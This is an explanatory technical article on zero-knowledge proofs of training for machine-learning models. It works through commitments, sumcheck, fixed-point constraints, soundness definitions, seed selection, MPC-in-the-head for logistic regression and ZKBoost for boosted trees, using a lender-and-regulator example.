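# Zero-knowledge proofs of training for deep networks

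## What a proof of training is and the cryptography behind it

A zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) is a cryptographic proof that running a stated training algorithm on a particular dataset produced a particular machine-learning model. The prover, who trained the model, makes the proof, and the verifier checks it without seeing the model or the data. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues formulated the idea and built a working version for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Later systems attempt the same for deep networks, the many-layered models behind modern AI, where the main obstacle is the time it takes to make the proof.

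Suppose a lender uses a model to approve loans, and a regulator suspects that it skipped a required safeguard, such as a training rule meant to keep decisions fair between groups of applicants. Handing over the training data and the model would settle the matter, but it would expose customers' financial histories and a trade secret. With a zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT), the lender publishes two short strings, one standing for the dataset and one for the model. It then proves that running the published algorithm on the data behind the first string gives the model behind the second. The regulator knows the algorithm's specification, including the number of steps, the learning rate and the batch size. Garg and colleagues point out that the regulator can also ask for further proofs about the same two strings, such as a proof that a given customer's refusal came from this model.

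A proof of training does not show where the data came from. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, gives the example of a bank that suspects a fintech company of training on its stolen customer records. An ordinary proof of training would not help the bank, because the company can train correctly on stolen data. Sharma therefore adds a separate check for overlap between the two datasets.

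### Training as a repeated step

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In its plainest form, gradient descent, training repeats one small calculation:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t; b_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of weights after step $t$, $b_t$ is the batch of training examples for that step, $L$ is the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is on the batch), and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step moves the weights the other way. For the logistic regression of Garg and colleagues, the gradient is $\frac{1}{B} X^{\top}(f(Xw) - y)$. Each of the $B$ rows of $X$ describes one borrower, $f$ turns each borrower's score in $Xw$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $y$ lists the actual outcomes, so $f(Xw) - y$ is the list of prediction errors.

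A run of 10,000 steps applies this function 10,000 times, each time to its own last output. The training data, starting weights, random seed, batch order and settings fully determine the result. The lender has to fix them before it proves anything, because otherwise it could swap records or reorder batches to search for inputs that lead to the model it wanted. *zkDL* (2023), an early system for deep networks, therefore has the prover put the data, labels and starting weights into one commitment at the outset.

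### Commitments and Merkle roots

A commitment is a short string that fixes a value without revealing it. To commit to the number 42, the lender appends a long random string, runs the result through a hash function, and publishes the output. A hash function turns any input into a short output, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output or find two inputs that produce the same one. The lender can later open the commitment by revealing 42 and the random string, but it cannot open it to 43. Without the random string, the regulator could discover the number early by hashing every plausible number and comparing the results with the published output.

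A Merkle tree works better for a long list. With eight records, the lender hashes each one, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, then two, then one. The last hash, called the Merkle root, commits to the whole list. To show that a certain record is in the list, the lender reveals the record and three other hashes, which let the regulator recompute the path up to the root. The number of hashes needed grows very slowly as the list gets longer. Garg and colleagues tested their system on 262,144 records, about 4 GB of data. A Merkle path through a list of that length has 18 hashes, less than a kilobyte in total.

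### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a commitment reveals the value, which the lender wants to avoid. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender prove something about the value without revealing it. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) describes them as protocols in which the verifier learns nothing except that the assertion is true.

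*(Defining) zero-knowledge proofs* uses a Sudoku puzzle as an example. The prover wants to show that it has a solution without revealing it. It secretly relabels the digits at random (every 1 becomes a 7, every 2 a 4, and so on) and commits to each relabelled cell. The verifier then names one row, column or box, the prover opens those nine cells, and the verifier checks that the digits are all different. Because of the relabelling, they reveal nothing about the solution. The verifier may instead ask to see the cells printed in the puzzle, to check that the relabelling is consistent. That makes 28 possible questions, and a prover with no solution must fail at least one of them. After 500 rounds, with a fresh relabelling each time, its chance of passing every round is about one in 80 million.

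In the Sudoku example, the puzzle is the statement, which both sides know, and the solution is the witness, the secret that makes the statement true. In a proof of training, the statement consists of the commitments and the algorithm. The witness is enormous because it contains all the data, all the weights, and every intermediate value of the computation. Three properties carry over from the Sudoku: an honest prover succeeds (completeness), a cheating prover almost never does (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true (zero knowledge). The next section defines these formally. Most systems in this field also aim for succinct proofs, which are much smaller and much faster to check than the computation they cover. Succinctness and zero knowledge are separate properties, though Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that blockchain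 developers often write "zk" for proofs that are succinct and hide nothing.

### Turning arithmetic into equations

Proof systems work in a finite field, which consists of the integers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, with every sum and product reduced modulo $p$. If $p$ is 17, then 9 + 12 = 4 and 5 × 7 = 1, so dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 7. In any such field, you can divide by any number except 0, nothing is rounded, and the usual algebra of polynomials holds. Real systems use far larger primes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives sizes of about 256 bits for proofs that rely on elliptic curves and 31 to 64 bits for some newer ones.

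Neural networks, however, train on real numbers. These are usually converted to fixed-point numbers, which store a real number as a whole multiple of a small unit such as 1/65,536. On this scale, 0.1 becomes 6,554. Negative numbers map to the upper half of the field, so −1 becomes $p$ − 65,536. Fixed-point numbers can be added directly, but the product of two of them is scaled twice and must be divided by 65,536. To multiply a gradient of 0.1 by a learning rate of 0.1, the prover computes 6,554 × 6,554 = 42,954,916, divides by 65,536, and drops the remainder. The result is 655, which represents about 0.009995 instead of 0.01.

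The prover now has to show that it did this division properly, and it does so with a constraint, a single polynomial equation over the field. For a product of $x$ and $y$ with result $z$ and remainder $r$ the constraint is

$$x \cdot y = 65{,}536 \cdot z + r$$

and in the example 42,954,916 = 65,536 × 655 + 28,836. The equation alone is not enough. In a finite field a cheating prover could pick any $r$ it liked and solve for $z$, so it must also show that $r$ lies between 0 and 65,535 and that $z$ is not absurdly large.

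Range checks of this kind are a natural job for a lookup argument, a proof that every value in a secret list appears in a public table. Here the table would hold the numbers from 0 to 65,535 and the secret list would hold the remainders. The same tool handles operations that are awkward to write as polynomials, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: the table then lists every allowed pair of input and output. Liao, Wang and colleagues, in *VeriLoRA*, use a version that rests on one identity. If the secret values are $s_i$, the table entries are $t_j$, and entry $t_j$ occurs $m_j$ times among the secret values, then

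$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}$$

for a number $\beta$ that the verifier picks at random. With a table of 0 to 7 and a secret list of 3, 3 and 5, both sides come to 2/(β+3) + 1/(β+5). Slip a 9 into the list and the left side gains a term 1/(β+9) that nothing on the right can match, except by a freak choice of $\beta$.

A zkPoT therefore proves a slightly different computation from the one that machine-learning engineers normally run. Garg and colleagues train in fixed point and replace the smooth curve $f$ with three straight segments, and they acknowledge that proving the unmodified algorithm would probably take more computation. (A later section covers how fixed-point gradients behave in deep networks.) In their timings, ordinary training took about 1 second, the same training in a 128-bit field took 11.5 seconds, and the part of the proof that depends on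 the model took 518 seconds. Leaving the processor's native arithmetic thus slowed training by a factor of about 11, and the model-dependent part of the proof took about 45 times as long as the slowed training. Checks on the data took roughly another hour, but the lender could reuse them for other models.

### Sumcheck on a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and writing a constraint for every individual multiplication would be impractical. Sumcheck avoids this with an interactive protocol for proving that a polynomial's values, summed over every combination of 0s and 1s in its variables, equal a claimed total. With $v$ variables the sum has $2^v$ terms, but the protocol needs only $v$ rounds. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks it against the previous claim and replies with a random number, which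 replaces that variable in later rounds. After the last round, the verifier only needs to check the value of the original polynomial at one random point.

Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, applied this to matrices. Take a product $C = AB$ small enough to follow by hand:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

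Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. Each matrix then has exactly one formula that gives the right entries and squares no variable, its multilinear extension: $A(i,k) = 1 + 2i + k$, $B(k,j) = 5 + 2k + j$ and $C(i,j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij$. The claim that $C$ is the product becomes a sum,

$$C(i,j) = \sum_{k \in \{0,1\}} A(i,k)\,B(k,j),$$

and since both sides are formulas, it must hold for any $i$ and $j$ in the field and not just for 0 and 1. The check runs as follows, with a prime large enough that none of these numbers wraps around.

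1. The verifier picks $i = 2$ and $j = 3$ at random and computes $C(2,3) = 100$.
2. The prover sends $g(k) = 40 + 18k + 2k^2$, which it claims is $A(2,k) \cdot B(k,3)$. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$.
3. The verifier picks $k = 7$ at random, computes $g(7) = 264$, and compares it with $A(2,7) \cdot B(7,3) = 12 \times 22 = 264$.

Suppose the prover had claimed 20 instead of 19 in the top left corner. The formula for $C$ would then give 102 at the point (2,3), but the true $g$ still adds up to 100, so the prover would have to send a quadratic other than the true one. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of $k$, and in a 128-bit field the chance that the verifier picks one of them is below one in $10^{38}$. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, distinct polynomials of low degree differ almost everywhere, so one random point is almost always enough to tell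 them apart.

The number of rounds grows in proportion to the logarithm of the matrices' size. According to Georgetown University's *Lecture 5*, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices naively took 2.17 seconds, the proof added 0.03 seconds, and the verifier needed 0.09 seconds and 264 bytes of messages. In Freivalds' older and even simpler test, the verifier multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results. This adds no work for the prover, but the verifier must have all of $C$. That rules the test out for a training run, where nearly every matrix product is a secret intermediate result.

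### Polynomial commitments and GKR

In step 3 the verifier computed $A(2,7)$ and $B(7,3)$ itself, but only because it knew both matrices. The regulator does not know the lender's weights, so the lender uses a polynomial commitment, which commits it to a whole polynomial and lets it later prove the polynomial's value at any chosen point. The lender commits to $1 + 2i + k$ beforehand, and when asked for the value at (2,7), it answers 12 with a short proof that 12 is correct. A Merkle root alone is not enough, because it can open only individual entries of a list, and the value at a random point depends on all of them. Some polynomial commitments build Merkle trees over an encoded version of the data, and others use elliptic curves.

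Two changes make this a usable proof. Plain sumcheck leaks a little information about the secret matrices because $g$ depends on them, and Liao and colleagues point to variants that hide the values of $g$. The prover can also generate the "random" numbers itself by hashing everything it has sent so far (the Fiat–Shamir transform), so a regulator doesn't have to supply them interactively.

For a network of many layers, sumchecks can run in a chain. The protocol for this is called GKR after its inventors, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. It starts with a claim about the output and works back to the input, using one sumcheck per layer to reduce each claim to a claim about the layer before. The verifier never sees the layers in between. It checks the remaining claims, which are about the data and the weights, against the polynomial commitments.

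### Why training is harder to prove than a prediction

The tools described so far are enough to prove a single prediction, and several systems do this for language models. Proving training is a much bigger task. A prediction is one forward pass through fixed weights, so the prover can commit to the weights once and reuse that commitment in every later proof. Training changes the weights at every step, so the prover must also prove that each step starts from the exact output of the previous one. Otherwise, it could splice together pieces of different runs.

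Each training step also includes a backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradient. The backward pass generally needs two matrix products for each one in the forward pass, and it reuses intermediate values that the prover must therefore keep. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on to the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. They report that the proof fits on one 80-gigabyte processor only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

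The prover must also account for the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write a training step for language models with an extra term $s_t$ for the optimizer's state. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, so the prover has to carry three numbers per weight from step to step instead of one. Because batches are chosen randomly, the prover also has to show that each batch matches the committed seed.

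Even a tiny model can have a long proof of training. Sharma trained one on a public dataset of credit-card defaults, with at most 23 facts about each customer and 256 customers in a batch. Each step took about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to check, and produced an 80-kilobyte proof. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would produce 800 megabytes of proofs, which would take the lender more than eight hours to generate and the regulator well over an hour to check.

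Researchers have responded in four ways. Some prove every training step and merge the proofs into a single short one. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes this approach for small-batch gradient descent. Liang and colleagues skip the training run and prove a property of the finished model, such as its loss on text that an auditor picks after the developer commits to the weights. Others have the developer commit to a record of the whole run and then prove only a random sample of it. The rest use no zero-knowledge proof of training and either rerun parts of the computation or trust a processor that signs a statement about the code it ran.

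## What the proof must guarantee

Before the regulator can rely on the lender's proof, someone has to define what counts as cheating. Garg and colleagues start by treating the training algorithm as a public function $C$ of two inputs, the data and the random choices made during training:

$$\text{model} = C(\text{data}, \text{rand})$$

Once both inputs are fixed, training must be able to produce only one model. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou et al., 2026) points out that ordinary floating-point code doesn't ensure this, because its results vary with the hardware, compiler and rounding mode. Fixed-point arithmetic meets the requirement.

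A proof of training then consists of three algorithms:

- $\mathsf{Commit}(\text{data}, \text{rand})$ outputs $\sigma$, a commitment to the data and the randomness.
- $\mathsf{Prove}(\text{data}, \text{rand})$ outputs the model, a commitment $\sigma'$ to the model, and a proof $\pi$.
- $\mathsf{Verify}(\sigma, \sigma', \pi)$ outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject.

Correctness means that the regulator always accepts an honest lender's proof:

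$$\Pr[\mathsf{Verify}(\sigma, \sigma', \pi) = 1] = 1$$

Soundness concerns a lender that outputs some other model, written $\text{model}^*$, with its own commitment $\sigma^*$ and proof $\pi^*$. For any commitment $\sigma$ that $\mathsf{Commit}$ produced, and any lender with realistic computing power,

$$\Pr[\mathsf{Verify}(\sigma, \sigma^*, \pi^*) = 1 \ \text{and}\ \text{model}^* \neq \text{model}] = \mathsf{negl}(\lambda)$$

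Here $\lambda$ is the security parameter, which sets the length of keys and hashes, and $\mathsf{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $\lambda$. The formula omits the condition that $\sigma^*$ must be a commitment to $\text{model}^*$. Without this condition, a lender could cheat by pairing an unrelated model with an honest commitment and proof.

Designers often accept a one in $2^{40}$ chance that a false proof passes in a live exchange, where the regulator would notice a failed attempt. They usually want a chance nearer one in $2^{128}$ for a proof that the lender produces alone, because the lender can keep trying in private until a false proof passes.

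Zero knowledge means that there is a simulator, an algorithm that sees neither the data nor the model, whose output nobody can feasibly tell apart from the real strings:

$$\mathsf{Sim}(1^\lambda) \approx (\sigma, \sigma', \pi)$$

Anything the regulator could work out from the real strings, it could equally have worked out from strings it made up itself.

Garg and colleagues add efficiency targets. If training takes time $T$, the proof's size must be sublinear in $T$, the prover's time should be $O(T \log T)$, and the verifier's time should be $O(T)$. A run ten times as long should take only slightly more than ten times as long to prove. MPC-in-the-head, a technique with a fast prover, misses the size target when used alone because its proofs are larger than the computation. zk-SNARKs, which are very short proofs, easily meet the size target, but Garg and colleagues put their overhead at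 a thousand times the training time or more.

The limit on verification time is loose, since it allows checking to take any constant multiple of the training time. In the prototype, the regulator spent 24 seconds checking the model-dependent part of a proof covering one second of ordinary training. A regulator with access to the data could have retrained the model in less time.

### Proving knowledge of the data

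The soundness formula only covers commitments that someone made honestly. If the lender publishes a string of random characters as its "commitment to the data", the definition gives no guarantee at all. Melissaris and colleagues use a stronger version for XGBoost, a popular method that builds a model out of many small decision trees. They write the statement as a relation between public values and a secret witness:

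$$R = \{((c_M, c_D), (M, D, r, \rho)) : c_M = \mathsf{Com}(M; r),\ c_D = \mathsf{Com}(D; \rho),\ M = \mathsf{Train}(D)\}$$

The regulator sees the commitments $c_M$ and $c_D$. The witness is the model $M$, the dataset $D$, and the random strings $r$ and $\rho$ used in the commitments. Knowledge soundness requires that a lender whose proof passes knows such a witness. Cryptographers make "knows" precise with an extractor, an algorithm that can recover the witness by running the prover repeatedly with different challenges.

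Proving only that a suitable witness exists would not be enough. In some commitment schemes, every string is a valid commitment to every possible value, given the right randomness, even though nobody can feasibly open one commitment to two different values. Any string the lender published would therefore be a valid commitment to some correctly trained model.

Melissaris and colleagues state these requirements formally using an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party. The lender gives this party its data and model, and the party tells the regulator only whether the relation holds. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the trusted party. In their protocol, the lender first proves that it can open each commitment and that every label in the data is 0 or 1.

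Even knowledge soundness only guarantees that the prover satisfies the proof's equations, which may allow results that the training algorithm would not. Melissaris and colleagues found such gaps in earlier proofs of training and prediction. A cheating prover could make an incorrectly trained model pass by pushing an intermediate value past the modulus so that it wrapped around. They added range checks to prevent this.

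### Public and hidden inputs

The regulator has to know which computation it is checking, so some facts about the training are always public.

| | Garg and colleagues, logistic regression | Melissaris and colleagues, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Public settings | Architecture, number of steps, learning rate, batch size | Number of trees, maximum depth, number of bins, learning rate, regularization |
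| Public data size | Number of records and features | Number of records and features |
| Hidden behind commitments | Records, randomness, weights | Records, trees, starting score |

Data size is hard to hide. The proof of Garg and colleagues grows in proportion to the number of records, so its length alone would reveal that number. A deep network's architecture is usually public for a related reason, because the layer sizes determine which equations the prover must satisfy.

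Padding can hide some of this. XGBoost prunes branches that do not improve the model, and revealing which branches it pruned would reveal the shape of each tree. Melissaris and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with dummy nodes, so the regulator learns only the maximum depth, but the lender has the extra work of proving the full-sized tree. A learning rate is easier to hide, because the lender can commit to it like any other number and prove that every step used it. The regulator would then need another proof that the hidden rate lies within an acceptable range.

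### Who chooses the randomness

For a neural network, the random choices include the starting weights and the order of the batches. If the lender could commit to any starting weights it liked, it could train a model on forbidden data, use the result as its "random" starting point, and then prove a short run on permitted data with a tiny learning rate. Committing to the starting weights, as *zkDL* does, stops the lender from changing them later but does not show that they were random. The proof can prevent this attack by deriving every random number from one short seed, but the protocol must still specify who picks the seed.

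If the lender picks it, the lender can try many seeds and prove only the run it likes best. Suppose one seed in a thousand gives the outcome it wants. A thousand tries will then find such a seed with a probability of about 63%. Each try normally costs a full training run, which is trivial for logistic regression and very expensive for a large network. (A later section gives the measured effect of choosing among seeds.)

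Garg and colleagues suggest that the verifier could generate the randomness instead, and say that their protocol adapts directly to this. The lender must commit to its data before the regulator chooses the seed, or it could arrange the records to suit the seed. The regulator must also be involved before training starts, so this option does not help with a model that already exists. Anyone else who relies on the proof has to trust that the regulator did not agree on a seed with the lender. Alternatively, the lender can commit to one random number and the regulator can reply with another, with the sum as the seed. The seed is then random as long as either of them chose randomly, and the regulator never sees it.

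A public beacon, which publishes a fresh random number at fixed times, removes the need for a particular regulator. Using one requires a reliable timestamp showing that the lender committed to its data before the number appeared, and a rule fixed in advance about which number counts. Otherwise the lender could wait for a number it prefers, or register many versions of its dataset and keep the one that turns out best.

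The last option is to compute the seed by hashing the commitment to the data. This needs no outside party, and the lender cannot directly choose a seed with some special structure. But the lender can still search for a favourable seed by trial and error, because changing the random string inside the commitment gives a new seed in microseconds. Hashing the commitment together with a later beacon value, or with a number from the regulator, prevents this.

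### What a true statement leaves open

With invented data, a lender can prove honest training and still end up with any model it wants. Take logistic regression with starting weights of zero, a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The lender wants the weights (0.3, −0.5), which it has chosen by hand. It makes up one borrower with the features (6, −10) and the label 1. At zero weights the model predicts 0.5, so the prediction error is −0.5, and the update is

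$$w = 0 - 0.1 \times (-0.5) \times (6, -10) = (0.3, -0.5)$$

If all the other records contain only zeros, the remaining training steps do not change the weights. The lender can then give a valid proof that training on its committed dataset produced these weights.

Garg and colleagues propose using digital signatures in a related case, where a developer trains a small model on features from a larger foundation model. The foundation model's operator signs its outputs, and the developer proves that it holds valid signatures on the data it used. They expect this to take far less computation than proving the training. A credit bureau could sign borrowers' records in the same way, but signatures on individual records would not stop the lender from selectively leaving out borrowers. To prevent that, the bureau would have to sign a commitment to the complete list. Even then, the signature would only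 show that the records came from the bureau, and they could still be inaccurate.

The proof also doesn't cover other training runs. A lender could train fifty models with different settings or subsets of the data, test them all privately against the regulator's fairness measure, and submit a valid proof for the one that scores best. To rule this out, the regulator would need something outside the proof, such as a requirement to register each run before it begins or an independent account of the computing power used.

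### How long the guarantees last

A commitment is binding if the lender cannot change the value, and hiding if nobody else can learn it. How long these properties last depends on which problems remain hard to solve, and the two main families of commitments rely on different problems.

One family uses elliptic curves, sets of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. Adding a point $G$ to itself $n$ times is quick, but recovering $n$ from the result is believed to be infeasible. This is called the discrete logarithm problem. A Pedersen commitment to a number $x$ is the point $xG + rH$, where $G$ and $H$ are public points and $r$ is random. Anyone who finds the $n$ for which $H = nG$ can open the same commitment to another number $x'$ by replacing $r$ with $r + (x - x')/n$, so binding depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard. The commitment hides $x$ even from someone who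 can solve that problem, because a random $r$ makes every point equally likely whatever $x$ is.

The other family uses hash functions and is binding because it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. Garg and colleagues chose a hash-based scheme called FRI because hashing is much faster than arithmetic on curves. A large quantum computer would solve discrete logarithms but would weaken good hash functions only modestly. Curve-based proofs also need hash functions if they use the Fiat–Shamir transform.

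The safety of elliptic curves became a more pressing question in December 2026. In a joint statement on 2 December, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the US government's main cybersecurity bodies, said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms.

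The best public clue is the NSA advisory's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes pairing-based cryptography, which many short proofs use, and most elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and would have led to much the same list without any new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also note that the guidance does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken. Hurst seems right to be cautious about what the wording proves. Still, a designer choosing a commitment scheme today has little reason to rely on the smaller curves, which are the size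 that curve-based proof systems typically use.

If such a curve did fail, a proof that the regulator had checked and timestamped before anyone could mount the attack would remain good evidence. New proofs, and old ones without a reliable date, would be worthless. The most serious damage would be to the commitments, because the regulator may come back years later with further questions about the same two strings, and by then the lender could open them to different data. To prevent this, the lender could make a second, hash-based commitment before the curve fails and prove that both contain the same values.

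Secrecy has to last longer than soundness, since an attacker can store a proof now and attack it later. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) contrasts the NSA, which has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, with ordinary people, who need not care if someone reads their shopping history that far in the future. Borrowers' financial records fall in between. A Pedersen commitment would keep them hidden even after someone broke its elliptic curve, unlike a scheme that relies on the curve for hiding as well as binding.

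Commitments can also be built on a third foundation, lattice problems, which underlie the main post-quantum standards. In the same week, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some of these problems. Matishak and Martin report that the attack lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. But those standards cover encryption and signatures, so a lattice-based proof of training would need its own security analysis.

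## Proving the training of logistic regression and boosted trees

A full-run proof covers every training step, so the regulator has to trust neither the lender nor the computers the lender used. If the lender skips a step, alters a gradient or swaps in a hand-made model, some constraint fails. Garg and colleagues argue that a check of the finished model's accuracy cannot replace this, because many safeguards are rules about how to train. Differentially private training, for example, adds random noise to each gradient to limit the influence of any one customer's record. A lender that left the noise out would probably end up with a more accurate model. They contrast their approach with Ligero++, an earlier proof system for linear regression, which proved only that the final model had a low error. (A later section covers newer proofs that a logistic regression model is close to the best possible.)

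### Multiparty computation in the head

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from data that none of them can see. Each party holds a share of every number. To share the number 7 among three parties, a dealer can pick a random line that equals 7 at 0, such as $7 + 3x$, and hand out its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two parties can use their shares to recover the line and read off the 7, but one party alone learns nothing about it. To add two shared numbers, each party adds its shares of them. More complicated curves can hide many numbers at once, and the prototype of Garg and colleagues packs 64 numbers into each curve.

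In "MPC-in-the-head", the lender simulates all the parties on its own computer. It commits to each party's view, meaning the shares the party started with and the messages it received. The regulator picks some parties at random, the lender opens their views, and the regulator checks that those parties followed the rules and that their messages agree. The prototype has 512 virtual parties, of which the regulator opens 64 under the paper's settings. To change the result, the lender would have to make about half the parties misbehave, so its chance of escaping detection is about

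$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{64} = 2^{-64}$$

That is low enough for a live exchange, but designers usually want $2^{-128}$ when the lender makes the proof alone. The opened views reveal nothing about the data, because any 64 shares are consistent with every set of hidden numbers.

On its own, this method would produce a huge proof, since each view includes a share of the whole dataset. The lender therefore opens only the smaller parts of each view and uses polynomial commitments for the dataset shares instead of opening them. Those shares enter the computation only through inner products, which multiply two lists entry by entry and add the results. The lender combines all the inner products into one claim and proves it with sumcheck. As a result, the proof grows slowly with the number of features. For a batch of 1,024 records, increasing the number of features from 128 to 1,024 raised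 the proof size from 623 to 765 kilobytes.

### Rounding and comparison

The virtual parties round a number by revealing a masked version of it. In the example from the first section, the lender needs to divide the product 42,954,916 by 65,536. The parties hold shares of the product and of a large random mask. They reveal the sum of the two, which hides the product, and use the last 16 bits of the sum to work out how much to subtract before dividing. If the last 16 bits of the mask are 20,000, the result is 655. If the mask's last 16 bits are 40,000, the addition carries over and the result is 656. The exact quotient is about 655.44, and with a random mask the parties round it up 44% of the time.

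The lender commits to these masks at the start, along with the rest of its randomness. If it chooses the masks itself, it can choose which way each product rounds. A one-unit change in a single product makes almost no difference, but there are a great many products, which is another reason to let the regulator supply the randomness.

Comparisons use the same technique. The simplified activation function is 0 below −1/2, 1 above 1/2, and a straight line in between, so each borrower's score needs two comparisons. The parties subtract the threshold from the score, add a large constant so that the top bit shows which is larger, and remove all the lower bits. In a comparison, a carry could flip the answer, so the lender must pick a mask that turns every lower bit of the revealed number into a 1. This rules out a carry and reveals nothing.

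Ordinary multiparty protocols often rely on a trusted dealer to hand out the masks and shares. Here the lender is the dealer, so it has to prove that it dealt honestly. It shows that the shares lie on curves of the right kind, that the masks are in range, and that each pass through the data uses the same records in the committed order.

It must also prove that two copies of the data match. A training step uses the data matrix once to compute scores and once, transposed, to compute the gradient, so the lender packs each batch both by row and by column. If $A$ is one copy and $B$ the other, the regulator picks random vectors $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the lender proves that

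$$\alpha A \beta^{\top} = \beta B \alpha^{\top}$$

If even one entry differed between the copies, this equation would almost certainly fail.

### What the proof costs

Garg and colleagues ran their test on a single processor thread, with 262,144 records of 1,024 features each.

| Phase | Prover time | Verifier time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online (depends on the model) | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |
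| Data checks | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Offline (masks and other randomness) | not timed | not timed | under 140 MB, estimated |

The total is under 350 MB, less than a tenth of the 4 GB dataset. Together, the online phase and data checks take the prover about 4,200 times as long as ordinary training (1 second), or 366 times as long as training in the 128-bit field (11.5 seconds). The online phase alone takes about 518 and 45 times as long, respectively.

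These ratios are rough. They leave out the offline phase, which the prototype does not implement and which its designers expect to require a lot of computation from the prover. But the 11.5-second baseline omits rounding and the activation function, which makes the overhead look larger than it should. The batch sizes also differed, with 256 records for the data checks and 1,024 for the online phase.

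For a lender with a single model, the overhead of about 4,200 is above the thousandfold minimum that Garg and colleagues give for general-purpose succinct proofs. If the lender reused the data checks for eight or more models, the overhead would fall below a thousand, still ignoring the offline phase.

The sizes in the test correspond to a single pass through the data, or 256 training steps. At the same rate, a hundred passes would take more than 14 hours of online proving and produce nearly 20 GB of proof.

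Its lower memory use is a stronger argument for the multiparty approach. Most succinct proof systems load every intermediate value of the computation at once, and Ligero++ ran out of memory on 2,000 records even with 64 GB. The multiparty simulation can work through the run one batch at a time, using about as much memory as the training itself. The lender can also split the polynomial checks into pieces that fit its machine, which makes the proof slightly larger. In principle, memory need not grow with the length of the run. The prototype does not yet work this way and ran on a machine with 512 GB, but its designers expect a streaming version to run on an ordinary laptop.

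### Checking boosted trees from the bottom up

XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree sorts borrowers by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether their income is below a threshold, and adjusts each borrower's score according to the leaf they reach.

Repeating this algorithm inside a proof would be very slow. XGBoost builds each tree from the top down, dividing the borrowers into two groups at every node. The proof would have to carry out each division without revealing which borrowers went into which group, which takes a lot of extra computation. It would also have to handle the trees in order, because each one depends on the scores from the trees before it.

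Melissaris and colleagues avoid this in ZKBoost by starting from the finished trees. The lender first works out which leaf every borrower reaches in every tree, and the running score after each tree. For each tree, it then proves three things:

1. Each borrower's answers lead to the stated leaf.
2. The totals at every node are correct. These add up two numbers per borrower, $g = p - y$ and $h = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current predicted probability of default and $y$ is the actual outcome.
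3. Each leaf's adjustment follows from its totals, and each split has the highest possible gain.

The gain measures how much a split improves the model. For any group of borrowers, let $G$ and $H$ be the totals of $g$ and $h$, and let $s = G^2/(H+\lambda)$. The gain compares this value for the two new groups with its value for the whole node:

$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{\text{left}} + s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{node}}) - \gamma$$

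Here $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are public settings that discourage overfitting. Suppose a node has four borrowers, two of whom defaulted, and the model currently gives each a 0.5 probability of default. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, a split that separates the defaulters from the others has a gain of ½(1/1.5 + 1/1.5 − 0), or about 0.67. A split that puts one defaulter and one non-defaulter in each group has a gain of 0. The lender has to show that no other available split has a higher gain than the one in its tree.

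These checks verify the whole training run even though they don't follow its order. The labels and starting score determine the totals at the top of the first tree, so with a fixed rule for ties, only one split can pass there. That split determines who reaches the next two nodes, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of the tree and to all later trees. Melissaris and colleagues prove that the checks pass exactly when the trees are the ones that training would have produced. The lender can prove different trees in parallel.

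To prove the totals, they adapt the lookup identity from the first section:

$$\sum_j \frac{v_j}{X + a_j} = \sum_i \frac{T_i}{X + i}$$

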